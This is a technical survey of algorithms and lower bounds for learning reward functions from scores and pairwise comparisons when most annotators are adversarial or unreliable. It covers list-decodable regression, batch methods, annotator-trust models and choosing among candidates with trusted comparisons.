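Karmalkar and colleagues proved that with exact scores a short list exists whenever the share of honest points with x·v = 0 is below α for every nonzero v. If the share can equal α, a short list may be impossible, as their earlier example with 0/1 features shows. For checklists, a version of their algorithm still works with random 0/1 features if all the weights have the same size and differ only in sign, so that every item counts equally for or against an answer. This version needs similar resources.

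An efficient algorithm also needs a sum-of-squares proof that the features are anti-concentrated. The proof uses a polynomial that equals 1 at zero and is small on average over the values of x·v. A polynomial with such a narrow spike needs a high degree, of order 1/α⁴ for normally distributed features. When α = 0.25, the table of averages must therefore cover products of about 256 variables, which explains the first exponent. The second exponent is the square of the first because the running time is about n^256 and n is about d^256.

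Karmalkar and colleagues found proofs of anti-concentration for normal distributions and for other spherically symmetric distributions with light tails. *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians* (2024) extends list-decodable regression to a wider class of "reasonably anti-concentrated" features, for scores without error.

### Evidence that single scores are expensive

Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that some of the gap between 6,400 scores and 10^666 is unavoidable. They consider statistical query algorithms that aim for an error of 1/4 when σ is at most α. Any such algorithm must estimate exponentially many averages, return an exponentially long list, or estimate some average so precisely that it would need about σ·d^Ω(1/√α) scores. The result rules out any algorithm in this class whose complexity is polynomial in both d and 1/α.

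The proof shows how an adversary can hide the direction v of the true weight vector. Among data points with the same score y, the honest ones have x·v close to y when σ is small, while their features in every perpendicular direction still follow a standard normal distribution. This cluster would reveal v, so the adversary adds corrupted points with the same score. It chooses their positions along v so that the low moments of the combined data (the averages of x·v, its square, its cube and so on) match those of a standard normal distribution.

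For example, at α = 0.25 and y = 1, the construction makes 34% of the points honest, all near 1 along v. The adversary could put another 16% of the points near 1 and the other 50% near −1. The average of x·v is then 0, the average square is 1 and the average cube is 0, just as for a standard normal distribution. The fourth moment is the first to differ, at 1 instead of 3. To find v from fourth moments, an algorithm needs averages of products of four features, and 100 features have 4.4 million such products. The adversary can match higher moments too by spreading the corrupted points over more values. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that some arrangement matches on the order of 1/√α moments at every score, but don't construct it explicitly.

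The adversary needs more corrupted points to disguise extreme scores, because the honest cluster is further from zero and takes more points to balance. The construction therefore makes half of the points honest at a score of 0, 11% at a score of 2 and 1.7% at a score of 3. Few honest scores are extreme, so the total corruption stays within the limit of 75% of the data.

In high dimensions, w could point in any of exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. An average that gives information about one direction gives almost none about the others, so an algorithm would have to test the directions nearly one by one or measure tiny deviations.

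The statistical query lower bound applies only to algorithms that use estimated averages, so it does not rule out methods that use exact data points. Gaussian elimination, for instance, can solve error-free parity problems that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn. Diakonikolas and colleagues derive a similar bound for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, which broadens the evidence but does not make it conclusive.

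The bound is also weak at α = 0.25, where 1/√α is only 2 and an unspecified small constant multiplies it. A far more efficient algorithm could exist without contradicting the theorem. The bound is stronger when honest data is rare. At α = 0.01, for example, 1/√α is 10.

Much of the difficulty appears to come from the corruption being arbitrary. If the other annotators were sincere and fell into groups, each with its own linear reward function, the task would be mixed linear regression. For k equally large and well-separated groups, Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in k.

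### Grouping scores by annotator

The problem becomes much easier if the dataset records which scores came from the same source. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each source provides a batch of n scores and that a share α of the batches are honest. If n were well above the number of features, d, a developer could fit a reward function to each annotator separately. The method is therefore useful when n is much smaller than d, such as when each annotator scores a few dozen outputs described by hundreds of features.

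Suppose the current estimate is a distance g from w. Each score produces a gradient, (estimate·x − y)x, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the squared error. At the best fit to the whole dataset, all the gradients together average to zero, but the honest ones average to a vector of length g. This difference adds at least αg² to the variance of the gradients. Single honest gradients already have a variance of about g² + σ², so the extra 0.25g² at α = 0.25 is hard to detect. Averaging the gradients within a batch of n scores divides the honest variance by n but leaves the extra αg² unchanged. With 40 scores per batch and a small σ, the honest variance is about 0.025g², ten times smaller than the extra variance. A multifilter, the splitting and reweighting method used for averages, can then separate the batches.

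The algorithm starts with all the batches in one cluster and repeats these steps:

1. Fit weights to the cluster with the Huber loss. The limit it places on large errors has to suit the distance between the fitted weights and w. If it is too low, the gradients flatten out, and if it is too high, the method needs many more batches. A subroutine therefore adjusts the weights and the limit together, based on the average size of the errors.
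2. Compute each batch's average absolute error. If these averages vary more than honest batches could, apply the multifilter to them.
3. Otherwise, find the direction in which the batch gradients vary most. If the variance is too high for honest batches, apply the multifilter along that direction.
4. If both checks pass, save the fitted weights as a candidate. Discard any cluster that falls below half of the honest share.

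Each batch needs at least on the order of log²(2/α)/α scores, which is about 17 at α = 0.25 if constants are ignored. The list has at most 4/α² = 64 candidates, and its error is of order σ·log(2/α)/√(nα) for batches of n scores. This is about σ when n = 17 and 0.4σ when n = 100. The limit for single scores is about 3.4σ, so grouping improves accuracy as well as speed.

The method still needs a lot of data. To reach an error of about σ when the noise is well-behaved, Das and colleagues require on the order of dn²log d honest batches, where n is the minimum batch size. With 100 features, that is about 130,000 honest batches and 530,000 in total, or nine million scores. If honest annotators all apply the same reward function, a developer can split a long record into several batches, so 53,000 annotators with 170 scores each would be enough. This is a worst-case bound with the constants left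 out, but a large company could collect that many scores.

The conditions on the data are milder too. The noise doesn't need to be normal, and the features need only have limited fourth moments, bounded length and enough variation in every direction. Independent yes/no items coded as −1 and 1 meet these conditions. An adversary who can cancel single checklist scores therefore cannot cancel whole batches. Das and colleagues also note that a few scores held back from a batch can show which candidate fits that annotator best, so a developer could sort annotators by taste without knowing which group is honest.

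### Smaller batches and the cross-candidate test

*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reduces the batch size further when α is small. It uses the fact that the average of y·x over honest data equals w when the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Each honest batch therefore gives a rough estimate of w, and finding w becomes the problem of estimating an average from mostly corrupted points.

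Before any refinement, the batch estimates have a spread of about 1/√n when σ is small. A list method that uses only variance has an error of about 1/√(nα), so n must be well above 1/α to bring the error below half the length of w. Diakonikolas and colleagues use sum-of-squares with moments up to order 2k and get an error of order kα^(−3/k)/√n.

Once a candidate is within 1/2 of w, the algorithm subtracts that candidate's predictions from all the scores. The remaining scores depend on a weight vector at most half as long as w, and a second round estimates that vector with half the error. At σ = 0.1, about four rounds reduce the error to the size of the noise. The algorithm can't identify which candidate is close to w, so it has to refine them all. If each candidate produced 16 new ones in every round, four rounds would give 65,536 candidates.

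To control the length of the list, Diakonikolas and colleagues developed a cross-candidate test. For each candidate, the algorithm tries to give the batches weights between 0 and 1 that meet two conditions:

- The weights add up to at least 0.9α of the number of batches.
- For every distant rival on the list, the batches that the rival fits at least as well as the candidate hold no more than a share α/20 of the weight.

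At α = 0.25, a candidate needs support from 22.5% of the batches and must fit better than each distant rival on 98.75% of that support. Fit is measured by the total squared error on each batch. The conditions are linear inequalities, so a computer can check them quickly.

A candidate close to w passes because the honest batches can serve as its support, and it fits nearly all of them better than any distant rival does. Other good candidates on the list may fit equally well, but they are close by, and the test only compares candidates that are far apart. Two distant candidates that both pass can share very little support, because on each shared batch at least one of them must lose or tie. At α = 0.25, sixteen passing candidates that are all far from one another would need at least 2.25 times the total weight of the batches, so there must be fewer than sixteen. The algorithm then removes near-duplicates.

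The full method needs batches of about k²α^(−6/k) scores, where the developer chooses k. Ignoring k² and constants, this is below 1/α only when k is greater than 6. With k² included, the smallest batch size at α = 0.25 is 128, at k = 4, compared with 17 for Das and colleagues. The full method needs smaller batches only when honest annotators are very rare. At α = 0.0001, the same calculation gives about 5,600 scores per batch instead of 980,000.

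The number of batches is a bigger problem because it grows as (kd)^O(k). The detailed bound contains the term (4kd)^(8k), which is about 10^102 for 100 features at k = 4. The table comparing the methods omits constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Scores per batch | Data needed | Candidates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2021) | 1 | d/α³ scores | 1/α | σ/α |
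| Karmalkar and colleagues | 1 | (d/α)^O(1/α⁴) scores | 1/α | σ/α plus the target error |
| Raghavendra and Yau | 1 | d^O(1/α⁴) scores | (1/σ)^O(log(1/α)) | σ/α^1.5 |
| Das and colleagues | 1/α | d/α² honest batches | 1/α² | σ/√(nα) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2025 | k²α^(−6/k) | (kd)^O(k)/α + 1/α³ batches | 1/α | kσα^(−3/k)/√n |

The cross-candidate test needs much less data than the rest of the 2025 algorithm, and it works on any list that contains a good candidate. Ignoring constants, it needs about 8 scores per batch at α = 0.25 and about 1,200 batches to prune a list of 64 with a 1% chance of failure. A developer could therefore use Das and colleagues' method to produce candidates and this test to shorten the list.

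Very small batches probably don't help much. If a fraction α of single scores is honest, grouping them at random into batches of n leaves a fraction αⁿ of the batches entirely honest. An efficient algorithm for batches of two with an honest fraction of 0.25 would therefore solve the problem for single scores with an honest fraction of 0.5. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this reduction to argue that the problem is likely to remain hard for batches much smaller than log(1/α).

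### Rounded, bounded and personal scales

Real scores are not exactly linear in the features because annotators round them, the scale has a top and a bottom, and people use it differently.

Rounding scores to steps of size h adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29h. The 2019 algorithms can treat this as noise, since Raghavendra and Yau, for example, only require honest scores to lie close to a linear function. But on a five-point scale where honest rewards have a standard deviation of one point, rounding alone gives σ = 0.29. Dividing by α = 0.25 gives an error above 1, which makes the guarantee vacuous. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, rounding to whole points gives a negligible σ of 0.014. If annotators use only multiples of ten, σ rises to 0.14 and the error is of order 0.6. Averaging within batches should reduce this error, although the batch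 theorems assume that noise is independent of the features, and rounding errors aren't quite independent.

A scale with fixed ends compresses the scores of the best and worst outputs. If the features are normally distributed, this shortens the estimated weight vector without changing its direction, because features perpendicular to w are independent of the score. The ranking of outputs therefore stays the same. The compression also adds noise, equivalent to σ = 0.11 if 5% of honest scores would fall beyond the ends of the scale and σ = 0.33 if about a third would.

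Differences between annotators matter more. Suppose an honest annotator reports a + b(w·x), where the offset a and scale b vary by annotator. In anonymous data, the offsets are noise. If they vary by 10 points and rewards vary by 20, they contribute σ = 0.5, twice the level at which the guarantee no longer guarantees anything. If the data is grouped by annotator, a developer can remove a by subtracting one of the annotator's scores from another. If each score is used in only one subtraction, this halves the number of data points but doesn't change the ratio of scoring error to reward.

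The stretch b is harder to remove. When b varies between annotators, honest annotators no longer share the single weight vector that the batch methods require. Dividing each annotator's scores by their standard deviation roughly corrects this if everyone sees a similar mix of outputs, but a standard deviation estimated from 17 scores is typically off by about 18%. If only the order of an annotator's scores is reliable, the developer can convert the scores to comparisons, which require different methods.

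## Learning from comparisons when few annotators are honest

A comparison carries less information than a score. An honest annotator with weights w tends to prefer a to b when w·x is positive, where x = a − b is the difference in features, so a comparison indicates only which side of a boundary x falls on. If nobody knows who made which comparison, the task is binary classification, and a corrupted majority can make learning impossible. Grouping the comparisons by annotator makes it possible again, but the amount of data needed varies enormously between methods.

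### Single comparisons as a classification problem

Klivans and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied classification with a corrupted majority. Their own algorithm returns one classifier instead of a list. Let opt be the lowest error rate that any classifier in the chosen class achieves on the whole dataset, honest and corrupted points together. With Q = 1/α, the returned classifier's error on honest data is at most

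Q·opt + ε,

where ε is a tolerance the developer chooses.

The factor Q comes from counting mistakes. Suppose the best classifier gets 2% of 10,000 comparisons wrong. In the worst case, all 200 mistakes fall on the 2,500 honest comparisons, an error rate of 8%. At opt = 12.5%, the bound reaches 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, and at 25% or more it gives no guarantee. This is consistent with the erasure argument, since an adversary who cancels the honest labels also makes every classifier wrong on about half the data.

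Ordinary human inconsistency is enough to make the guarantee useless at α = 0.25. If judges agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time, each of them errs on roughly 15% to 28% of pairs. If the other annotators are about as inconsistent, opt is at least 15%, and four times that is more than 50%, even if nobody is hostile. The guarantee better suits a dataset in which nearly all the labels fit one rule but the items are strange, such as when someone has planted thousands of unusual answer pairs.

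Any classifier that achieves opt on the whole dataset satisfies the bound, so the hard part is finding one. For linear classifiers this is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently on every dataset. Klivans and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can sample unlabelled items from the same distribution as the honest ones. Their algorithm has three steps:

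1. Look for a low-degree polynomial that is tiny on average over the reference items but adds up to a large total over the dataset.
2. Discard the data points where this polynomial is largest, and repeat until no such polynomial remains.
3. Fit a polynomial to the remaining labels by minimising the total absolute error, and classify items by whether it exceeds a threshold.

The second step discards points above a cut-off only if the dataset contains at least 2Q/ε times as many of them as honest data would. At α = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, 2Q/ε is 160, so each round removes at least 160 points for every honest point it removes.

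The proof also needs *sandwiching polynomials*, a pair that lies above and below the best classifier everywhere, with a small average gap between them on honest data. An ordinary approximation can be poor where honest items are rare, and an adversary would put its points there. The gap between sandwiching polynomials is itself a polynomial, so the filter keeps the average gap small on whatever data remains.

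For a single linear classifier with normally distributed features, the running time is about d^(Q²/ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 160,000, so nobody could run the algorithm at that setting, even though its running time is polynomial in d.

In general, no algorithm can improve much on Q·opt. Whether honest judges hold w or −w, an adversary can make 2,500 labels follow w and 7,500 follow −w. Klivans and colleagues use this version of the two-worlds argument to prove that no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q·opt for any class that contains both a classifier and its opposite. They prove the full lower bound of Q·opt only for the class of all possible labellings of a finite set of items, where the adversary copies every honest point and reverses its label. Both constructions have Q·opt close to 1, so they don't rule out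 an error below 8% when opt is 2%.

A low opt is also less reassuring when the class of classifiers is flexible. Suppose each output has 100 yes/no features, and the learner considers every rule under which an extra "yes" never turns a good output into a bad one. Among 10,000 random outputs, there is about a 1 in 30,000 chance that some output has every "yes" that another has. So whatever the labels are, some rule in the class almost certainly fits them all, and opt is 0. If honest judges call every output good and an adversary adds as many outputs labelled bad, the data looks the same as if the honest judges had called every output bad and the adversary had added the good ones. Klivans and colleagues prove that learning this class takes a number of samples exponential in d, even when half the data is honest. Large neural reward models can also fit almost any labels, so a low training error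 on the whole dataset is weak evidence that the honest labels were learnable.

All of this assumes that the adversary only adds data, although Klivans and colleagues expect the result to hold if the adversary also replaces a small share of the honest points. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary who replaces a share η of the data. It reduces the error bound from about 2η to η + ε by using a classifier that gives some of its answers at random. For each candidate rule, the method estimates how much of the data must have been corrupted if that rule were true. It then finds a random mixture of classifiers whose error against each candidate is no larger than the estimate for that candidate. With a quarter of the data replaced, the bound falls from about 50% to about 25%. With three quarters replaced, the bound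 is about 75%, which is worse than the 50% error of random guessing.

### Why three answers are harder to cancel than one

An adversary has more trouble cancelling honest answers when the dataset records which ones came from the same annotator. Meister and Valiant worked out exactly how much more. In their model there are n yes/no questions, such as whether answer a is better than answer b, and each annotator answers r of them, chosen at random. A share α of the annotators are honest. Each of their answers is wrong with probability at most p, independently of the others. With help from a few trusted answers, the learner can recover almost all the right answers if

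α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

To see why, take any r questions. There are 2^r possible patterns of answers, and in pure noise each would have a share of 1/2^r. An honest annotator gets all r answers right with probability at least (1 − p)^r, so the right pattern has a share of at least α(1 − p)^r. The condition makes this larger than 1/2^r, so the right pattern is more common than it would be in noise, whatever the corrupted annotators do.

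If α is at or below the threshold and honest annotators err with probability exactly p, the corrupted annotators can completely hide the true preferences. Honest annotators give the correct pattern of answers at least as often as any other, so at this α they contribute at most 1/2^r to the probability of each pattern. The corrupted annotators can raise every pattern's probability to exactly 1/2^r, making the answers indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. With r = 1, the threshold is 1/(2 − 2p), the limit for single answers.

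When a quarter of annotators are honest (α = 0.25) and make no errors, two answers per annotator are just too few. The correct pattern of answers has a 25% share, and the corrupted annotators can spread their 75% evenly over the other three patterns, making all four equally common. With three answers per annotator, the correct pattern still has at least 25%, while random answering would give each of the eight patterns 12.5%. If honest annotators err a quarter of the time, the learner needs four answers per annotator, which gives the correct pattern at least 7.9%, compared with 6.25% under random answering. With ten answers per annotator and no errors by honest annotators, an honest fraction just above 1 in 1,024 is enough.

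Close pairs require many more answers. When two responses differ in reward by only 0.2, Bradley-Terry judges choose the worse one 45% of the time, and the threshold at α = 0.25 rises to 15 answers each.

### From forbidden patterns to right answers

To use this excess, the learner takes every set of r questions and forbids each pattern whose share is 1/2^r or less. With enough annotators per set, this never forbids the right pattern but always forbids at least one other, because 2^r shares that were all above 1/2^r would add up to more than 1. The result is a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a full set of answers must avoid every forbidden pattern.

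Such a puzzle has few solutions that differ substantially. The solutions can never show all 2^r patterns on any r questions, since at least one is forbidden. This gives them a low VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied a family of labellings is. By a theorem of Haussler, there is a list of at most

e(r + 1)(2e/ε)^r

sets of answers such that every solution matches one of them on all but a share ε of the questions. The length of the list does not depend on n. Choosing from it takes on the order of

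(1/ε)(r log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

trusted answers, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For r = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 115 if we ignore constants, whether the dataset has a thousand questions or a million.

Working with the list directly seems to take time of order n^r or more, so Meister and Valiant also give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to n. It is easiest to follow for r = 2, which is enough when honest annotators make no errors and α is above 1/4. Every pair of questions then has a forbidden pattern. If the forbidden pattern is "yes to x, no to y", a yes to x implies a yes to y. For each other question y, at least one of the two answers to x settles it, so one of those answers must settle at least half of the other questions. Meister and Valiant call this the optimistic answer to x and its opposite the pessimistic one. Their algorithm works in rounds:

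1. Guess the pessimistic answer to every open question.
2. Compare the guesses with a random sample of trusted answers.
3. If they all match, accept the guesses, since nearly all of them are very likely right.
4. If one does not match, that question has its optimistic answer, which settles at least half of the other open questions. Start again with the rest.

For larger r, the algorithm provisionally forbids an optimistic pattern on each set of r − 1 questions, then on each set of r − 2, and so on down to single questions. To run this fast, it needs more trusted answers, on the order of 4^r log(1/δ)/ε, which is about 2,900 in the same example.

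The learner needs at least one trusted answer, because the constraints may allow both the right answers and their exact opposites. One trusted answer is enough to decide between those two, but getting every question right can take a number of trusted answers proportional to n.

The main obstacle is the number of annotators, which must be of order n^r because each set of r questions needs its own group. With 1,000 comparisons, there are 166 million sets of three. Reliably distinguishing a 25% share from a 12.5% share on all of them takes about 490 annotators per set, or 81 billion in total. Fewer are needed if each annotator answers more questions. An annotator who answers 100 questions covers 161,700 sets of three, so about 500,000 such annotators would be enough. A popular chat product has that many users, though few would answer 100 questions.

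Meister and Valiant also found that, for r = 2, following longer chains of implications reduces the number of question sets needed from about n² to about n^1.5. They doubt that an efficient algorithm of this kind could work with fewer than n^(r/2) sets.

The method treats comparisons as unrelated questions and doesn't fit a reward function, so what it learns about one pair does not help with another that has similar features, and it cannot rank new outputs. A developer could fit an ordinary reward model to the recovered answers, of which only a share ε are wrong. But the theorem allows all the wrong answers to fall in a single topic, so the developer should still check important topics separately.

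### Completing a table of ratings

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, earlier studied the opposite trade-off, with about as many annotators as items but far more answers from each. In their setting, n annotators rate m items with quality between 0 and 1, and the project's manager also rates a few. The goal is to find the best fraction β of the items. Comparisons fit this setting if each statement of the form "a is better than b" counts as an item, with quality 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Putting the two answers in random order makes about half the statements true, so β = 0.5.

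Honest annotators roughly agree on which items are best, so they should form one large cluster. If they make up a share α of all annotators, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, or four at α = 0.25. The manager could check each cluster against a few ratings and keep the best. But an algorithm can't find the clusters by comparing annotators two at a time, because two people who each rate a small random selection from a large collection usually have no items in common.

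Steinhardt and colleagues therefore look for structure in the whole table of ratings. Let A have one row per annotator and one column per item, with zeros for missing ratings. Their algorithm finds a table M of the same size, with entries between 0 and 1, that maximises

Σ AᵢⱼMᵢⱼ.

An entry of M near 1 means that item j is one of annotator i's favourites. Two further constraints apply:

- Each row of M adds up to at most βm, the number of favourites an annotator may have.
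- The nuclear norm of M is at most (2/(αε))√(αβnm).

The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, is a tractable substitute for rank, so limiting it pushes M towards a few shared patterns of favourites. If αn honest annotators all have the same βm favourites, their part of M is a block of ones with nuclear norm √(αβnm). The limit must be at least 1/α times this norm, because adversaries can fill the table with shuffled copies of that block. The remaining factor of 2/ε restricts the adversaries' influence on the honest rows, and Steinhardt and colleagues are not sure it is necessary.

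If only 10% of items are good, honest annotators give few high ratings. Without the limit on each row, a spammer who gives the maximum rating to a random half of the items would have too much influence.

Once the algorithm has M, it scores each row by how well its favourites match the manager's ratings, averages the αn best rows and rounds the result to a set of items. The average quality of this set is within ε of the best possible if each annotator rates on the order of

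1/(βα³ε⁴)

items and the manager rates about 1/(βε²), up to a logarithmic factor. Neither number grows with the dataset as long as the number of annotators grows along with the number of items. At α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the formulas give 80,000 ratings per annotator and, with the logarithm included, about 180 for the manager.

The manager's workload is close to the minimum. The manager cannot skip the work, because the two-worlds argument applies here too, with adversaries who copy the honest annotators but shuffle the items. The annotators could probably do less work. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²) ratings per annotator might be enough, which would be about 140 here.

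Honest annotators can be harsh or lenient in this model. The proof requires that they err independently, and that when the manager rates one item above another, each honest annotator's average ratings differ in the same direction by at least 1/L as much. The final error is then at most (L + 1)ε. If honest annotators judge statements correctly 75% of the time, L is 2, so keeping the final error to 0.2 requires ε to be about 0.067. The number of items each annotator must rate grows as 1/ε⁴, so each must rate 81 times as many as at ε = 0.2.

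The table compares the two approaches for 100,000 comparisons at α = 0.25, with error-free honest annotators, ε = 0.2 and constants left out.

| Method | Annotators | Answers from each | Trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meister and Valiant, linear-time algorithm | 10^15 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | 100,000 | 80,000 | 180 |

Meister and Valiant ask whether any method could work with only a few answers from each annotator and a number of annotators proportional to n. Standard matrix completion seems unlikely to do so. A table with only r ratings per row always fits some matrix of rank r, and such a matrix can describe at most about r groups of annotators. Matrix completion would therefore fail once the honest fraction fell below 1/r, while Meister and Valiant's method can tolerate a much smaller fraction, 1/2^r.

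### Weighting annotators by how they agree

Methods that developers could use today need much less data but assume more about the corrupted annotators. The methods below use only the answers already collected, though a developer who can still reach the annotators can test them with trusted questions.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies a spectral method from Parisi and colleagues (2014). All annotators answer the same questions. If their errors are independent, the covariance between two annotators' answers is proportional to the product of their margins over chance accuracy, so good annotators' answers correlate with each other but not with a guesser's. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives each annotator a weight that reflects their margin over chance, and a weighted vote decides each comparison.

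These weights can help even when most annotators are guessing. If five honest annotators are right 82% of the time and 15 others guess, a simple majority of all 20 is right about 77% of the time, while a majority of the five honest ones is right 96% of the time. With enough questions, the guessers' weights approach zero and the weighted vote's accuracy approaches 96%. Chhan and colleagues tested milder cases, with simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people who mostly made errors on 15% to 40% of questions. The weighted vote's advantage over a simple majority was largest when annotators differed most in accuracy.

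The method fails when annotators coordinate, because their answers vary together too. If three quarters of the crowd share a preference, they dominate the leading eigenvector, and the weighted vote reflects their preference. Chhan and colleagues therefore assume that a majority, at least about 51%, shares the preferences they want to learn. They aim to detect smaller groups with consistent views.

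Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build annotator reliability into the Bradley-Terry model, so annotators no longer need to answer the same questions. Annotator k has a trust value tₖ, and prefers a to b with probability

σ(tₖ(r(a) − r(b))).

Training fits the rewards and the trust values together. An annotator's trust value rises if their choices agree with the current reward model, moves towards zero if their choices look unrelated to it, and becomes negative if their choices consistently oppose it. When an annotator's trust value is negative, the model treats their choices as reversed and learns from them that way.

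As with random flips, the data alone cannot determine the sign of r, because reversing the signs of r and all the trust values together fits the data equally well. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones. When that held in their simulations, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time. Annotators who guess count toward neither group, so it could be enough for a quarter of annotators to be honest if fewer than a quarter hold the opposite preferences. If adversarial annotators outnumber reliable ones, a few trusted comparisons could determine the sign.

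Trusted comparisons would not help if the majority's preferences differ from the honest annotators' but are not their opposite. If 75% of annotators prefer long answers, the shared reward function r mostly reflects that preference. The honest annotators' trust values then depend on how much their choices agree with r, and neither r nor −r describes what they want.

### Listing reward functions from comparisons

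None of these methods returns a list of reward functions, and no published algorithm seems to do so for Bradley-Terry data when most annotators are corrupted. Charikar and colleagues' method does not solve this problem because its guarantee for linear classification is vacuous.

The closest result in robust statistics assumes full rankings and an honest majority. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) studies the Mallows model, in which each voter ranks all the alternatives and a ranking becomes less likely with every pair it orders differently from a central ranking. Liu and Moitra's algorithm approximately recovers the central ranking when fewer than 10% of voters collude, and its accuracy does not worsen as the number of alternatives grows. They left other ranking models as an open question.

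If the dataset groups comparisons by annotator, the list methods for averages offer a partial substitute. The developer can average, over each annotator's n comparisons, the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. If pairs are assigned at random and the feature differences a − b follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, an honest annotator's average points along w, apart from sampling error of at most 1/√n in any direction. Its expected length is about 0.8 for annotators who never err and 0.4 for those who err at random on a quarter of pairs. The honest annotators' averages therefore cluster with limited spread, and a multifilter can list candidates for the cluster's centre whatever the other annotators answered.

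At α = 0.25, the error in the best candidate is of order 2/√n, or 0.2 if each annotator makes 100 comparisons. If judges err on a quarter of pairs, the candidate is then within 30 degrees of w, so it ranks at least five out of six random pairs as w would. With 100 features, the list methods need about 400 annotators, or 40,000 comparisons in total. These estimates omit constant factors, which could raise them considerably. For instance, with the factor of 12.6 from the counting proof for averages, each annotator would need to make about 4,000 comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

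The substitute recovers only the direction of w, which is enough for ranking but not for predicting how consistently people choose. It also assumes that honest annotators share the same weights and that the features are close to normally distributed. If the features are skewed, the average may point in a different direction from w, no matter how many comparisons each annotator makes. A language model's internal representations are not guaranteed to be close to normal, so a developer would have to check the distribution of feature differences before trusting the list.

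## Choosing from the list with trusted comparisons

The developer can use trusted comparisons to choose a reward function from the list of candidates. The untrusted data can't settle the choice, because every candidate on a good list is supported by a plausible group of data points. The number of trusted comparisons required depends mainly on how much the candidates differ and how often the trusted judges err, and only slightly on the length of the list. The calculations here assume that the trusted pairs resemble the outputs the reward model will later score.

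### Lists and trusted data

Suppose the trusted judge never errs and one candidate is perfect. A candidate that is wrong on 5% of pairs survives one random trusted comparison with probability 0.95, and k of them with probability 0.95^k. Each comparison therefore cuts the expected number of such candidates still on the list by 5%, so the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of m, the number of candidates. Doubling m adds only about 14 comparisons.

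Any method needs at least log₂ n trusted comparisons to choose among n candidates. There are only 2^k possible patterns of k yes/no answers, so k comparisons can lead to at most 2^k different choices. Choosing among 20 candidates therefore takes at least five comparisons.

Charikar and colleagues also show the reverse reduction, which turns a method that needs k trusted points into one that produces a list of about (1/α)^k candidates. This is a poor way to build a list, but it gives a lower bound on the number of trusted points. If a list with error ε needs at least L entries, a learner needs at least about log L / log(1/α) trusted points to reach the same error. For normally distributed points at α = 0.25, an error of 0.01 requires more than 10^260 entries, and therefore more than 430 trusted points.

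### Twenty candidates at 95% confidence

With 20 candidates, one of them perfect, a developer might want at most a 5% chance that any candidate with an error above 5% survives. The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Since 0.95^k is at most e^(−0.05k), it is enough that

20 × e^(−0.05k) ≤ 0.05,

which gives k = ln(400)/0.05, or about 120 trusted comparisons.

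If no candidate is perfect, one mistake no longer rules a candidate out. The developer has to estimate each candidate's accuracy and pick the highest. For the winner to be within 5 points of the best candidate, it is enough that every estimate is within 2.5 points of the truth, since the winner's estimate might be 2.5 points too high and the best candidate's 2.5 points too low. By Hoeffding's inequality, each estimate misses by more than that with probability at most 2e^(−2k × 0.025²). The union bound over 20 candidates then requires

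40 × e^(−0.00125k) ≤ 0.05,

so k = ln(800)/0.00125, or about 5,350.

Between these cases, the number of trusted comparisons needed depends on the best candidate's error rate. If it is wrong on 1% of pairs, a more exact bound shows that about 540 comparisons are enough to exclude every candidate that is wrong on more than 6%. Small error rates are easier to tell apart because the measured rate varies less from sample to sample than it does near 50%. Meister and Valiant use this fact in their proof. Their list contains a set of answers that is wrong on at most ε/2 of the questions, and they keep whichever set agrees best with the trusted answers. The number of trusted answers they need therefore grows as 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/ε².

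The length of the list matters much less. Four unpruned rounds of refinement could produce 65,536 candidates, which would raise the first figure from 120 to about 280 and the second from 5,350 to about 11,800.

### A tournament between candidates

For averages of normally distributed points, Chen and colleagues choose from the list with a tournament. They start with candidates μ₁, …, μ_L, at least one of which, μ*, lies within ε of the true average μ. Points have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The tournament works as follows:

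1. Take every pair of candidates that are at least 4ε apart.
2. Project each trusted point onto the line through the two candidates, and measure its position from their midpoint.
3. Average these positions. The candidate on that side of the midpoint wins the match.
4. Return any candidate that wins all its matches.

In a match between μ* and a rival, μ* is at least 2ε from the midpoint. The true average may be up to ε closer to the rival than μ* is, so the mean of the projected points is still at least ε from the midpoint on μ*'s side. The average of k projected points has a standard deviation of 1/√k, whatever the number of features. The chance that this average falls on the rival's side is at most e^(−kε²/2).

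The union bound needs to cover only the matches involving μ*, and there are at most L − 1 of them. With k on the order of log(L/δ)/ε² trusted points, μ* wins all its matches with probability at least 1 − δ, and in that case there is a candidate to return. Every match can use the same trusted points.

Any other undefeated candidate must lie within 4ε of μ*, because otherwise the two would have been compared and μ* would have won. Chen and colleagues conclude that the returned candidate is within 8ε of μ, although the triangle inequality gives 5ε. To get a final error of ε, they start with a list accurate to within ε/8.

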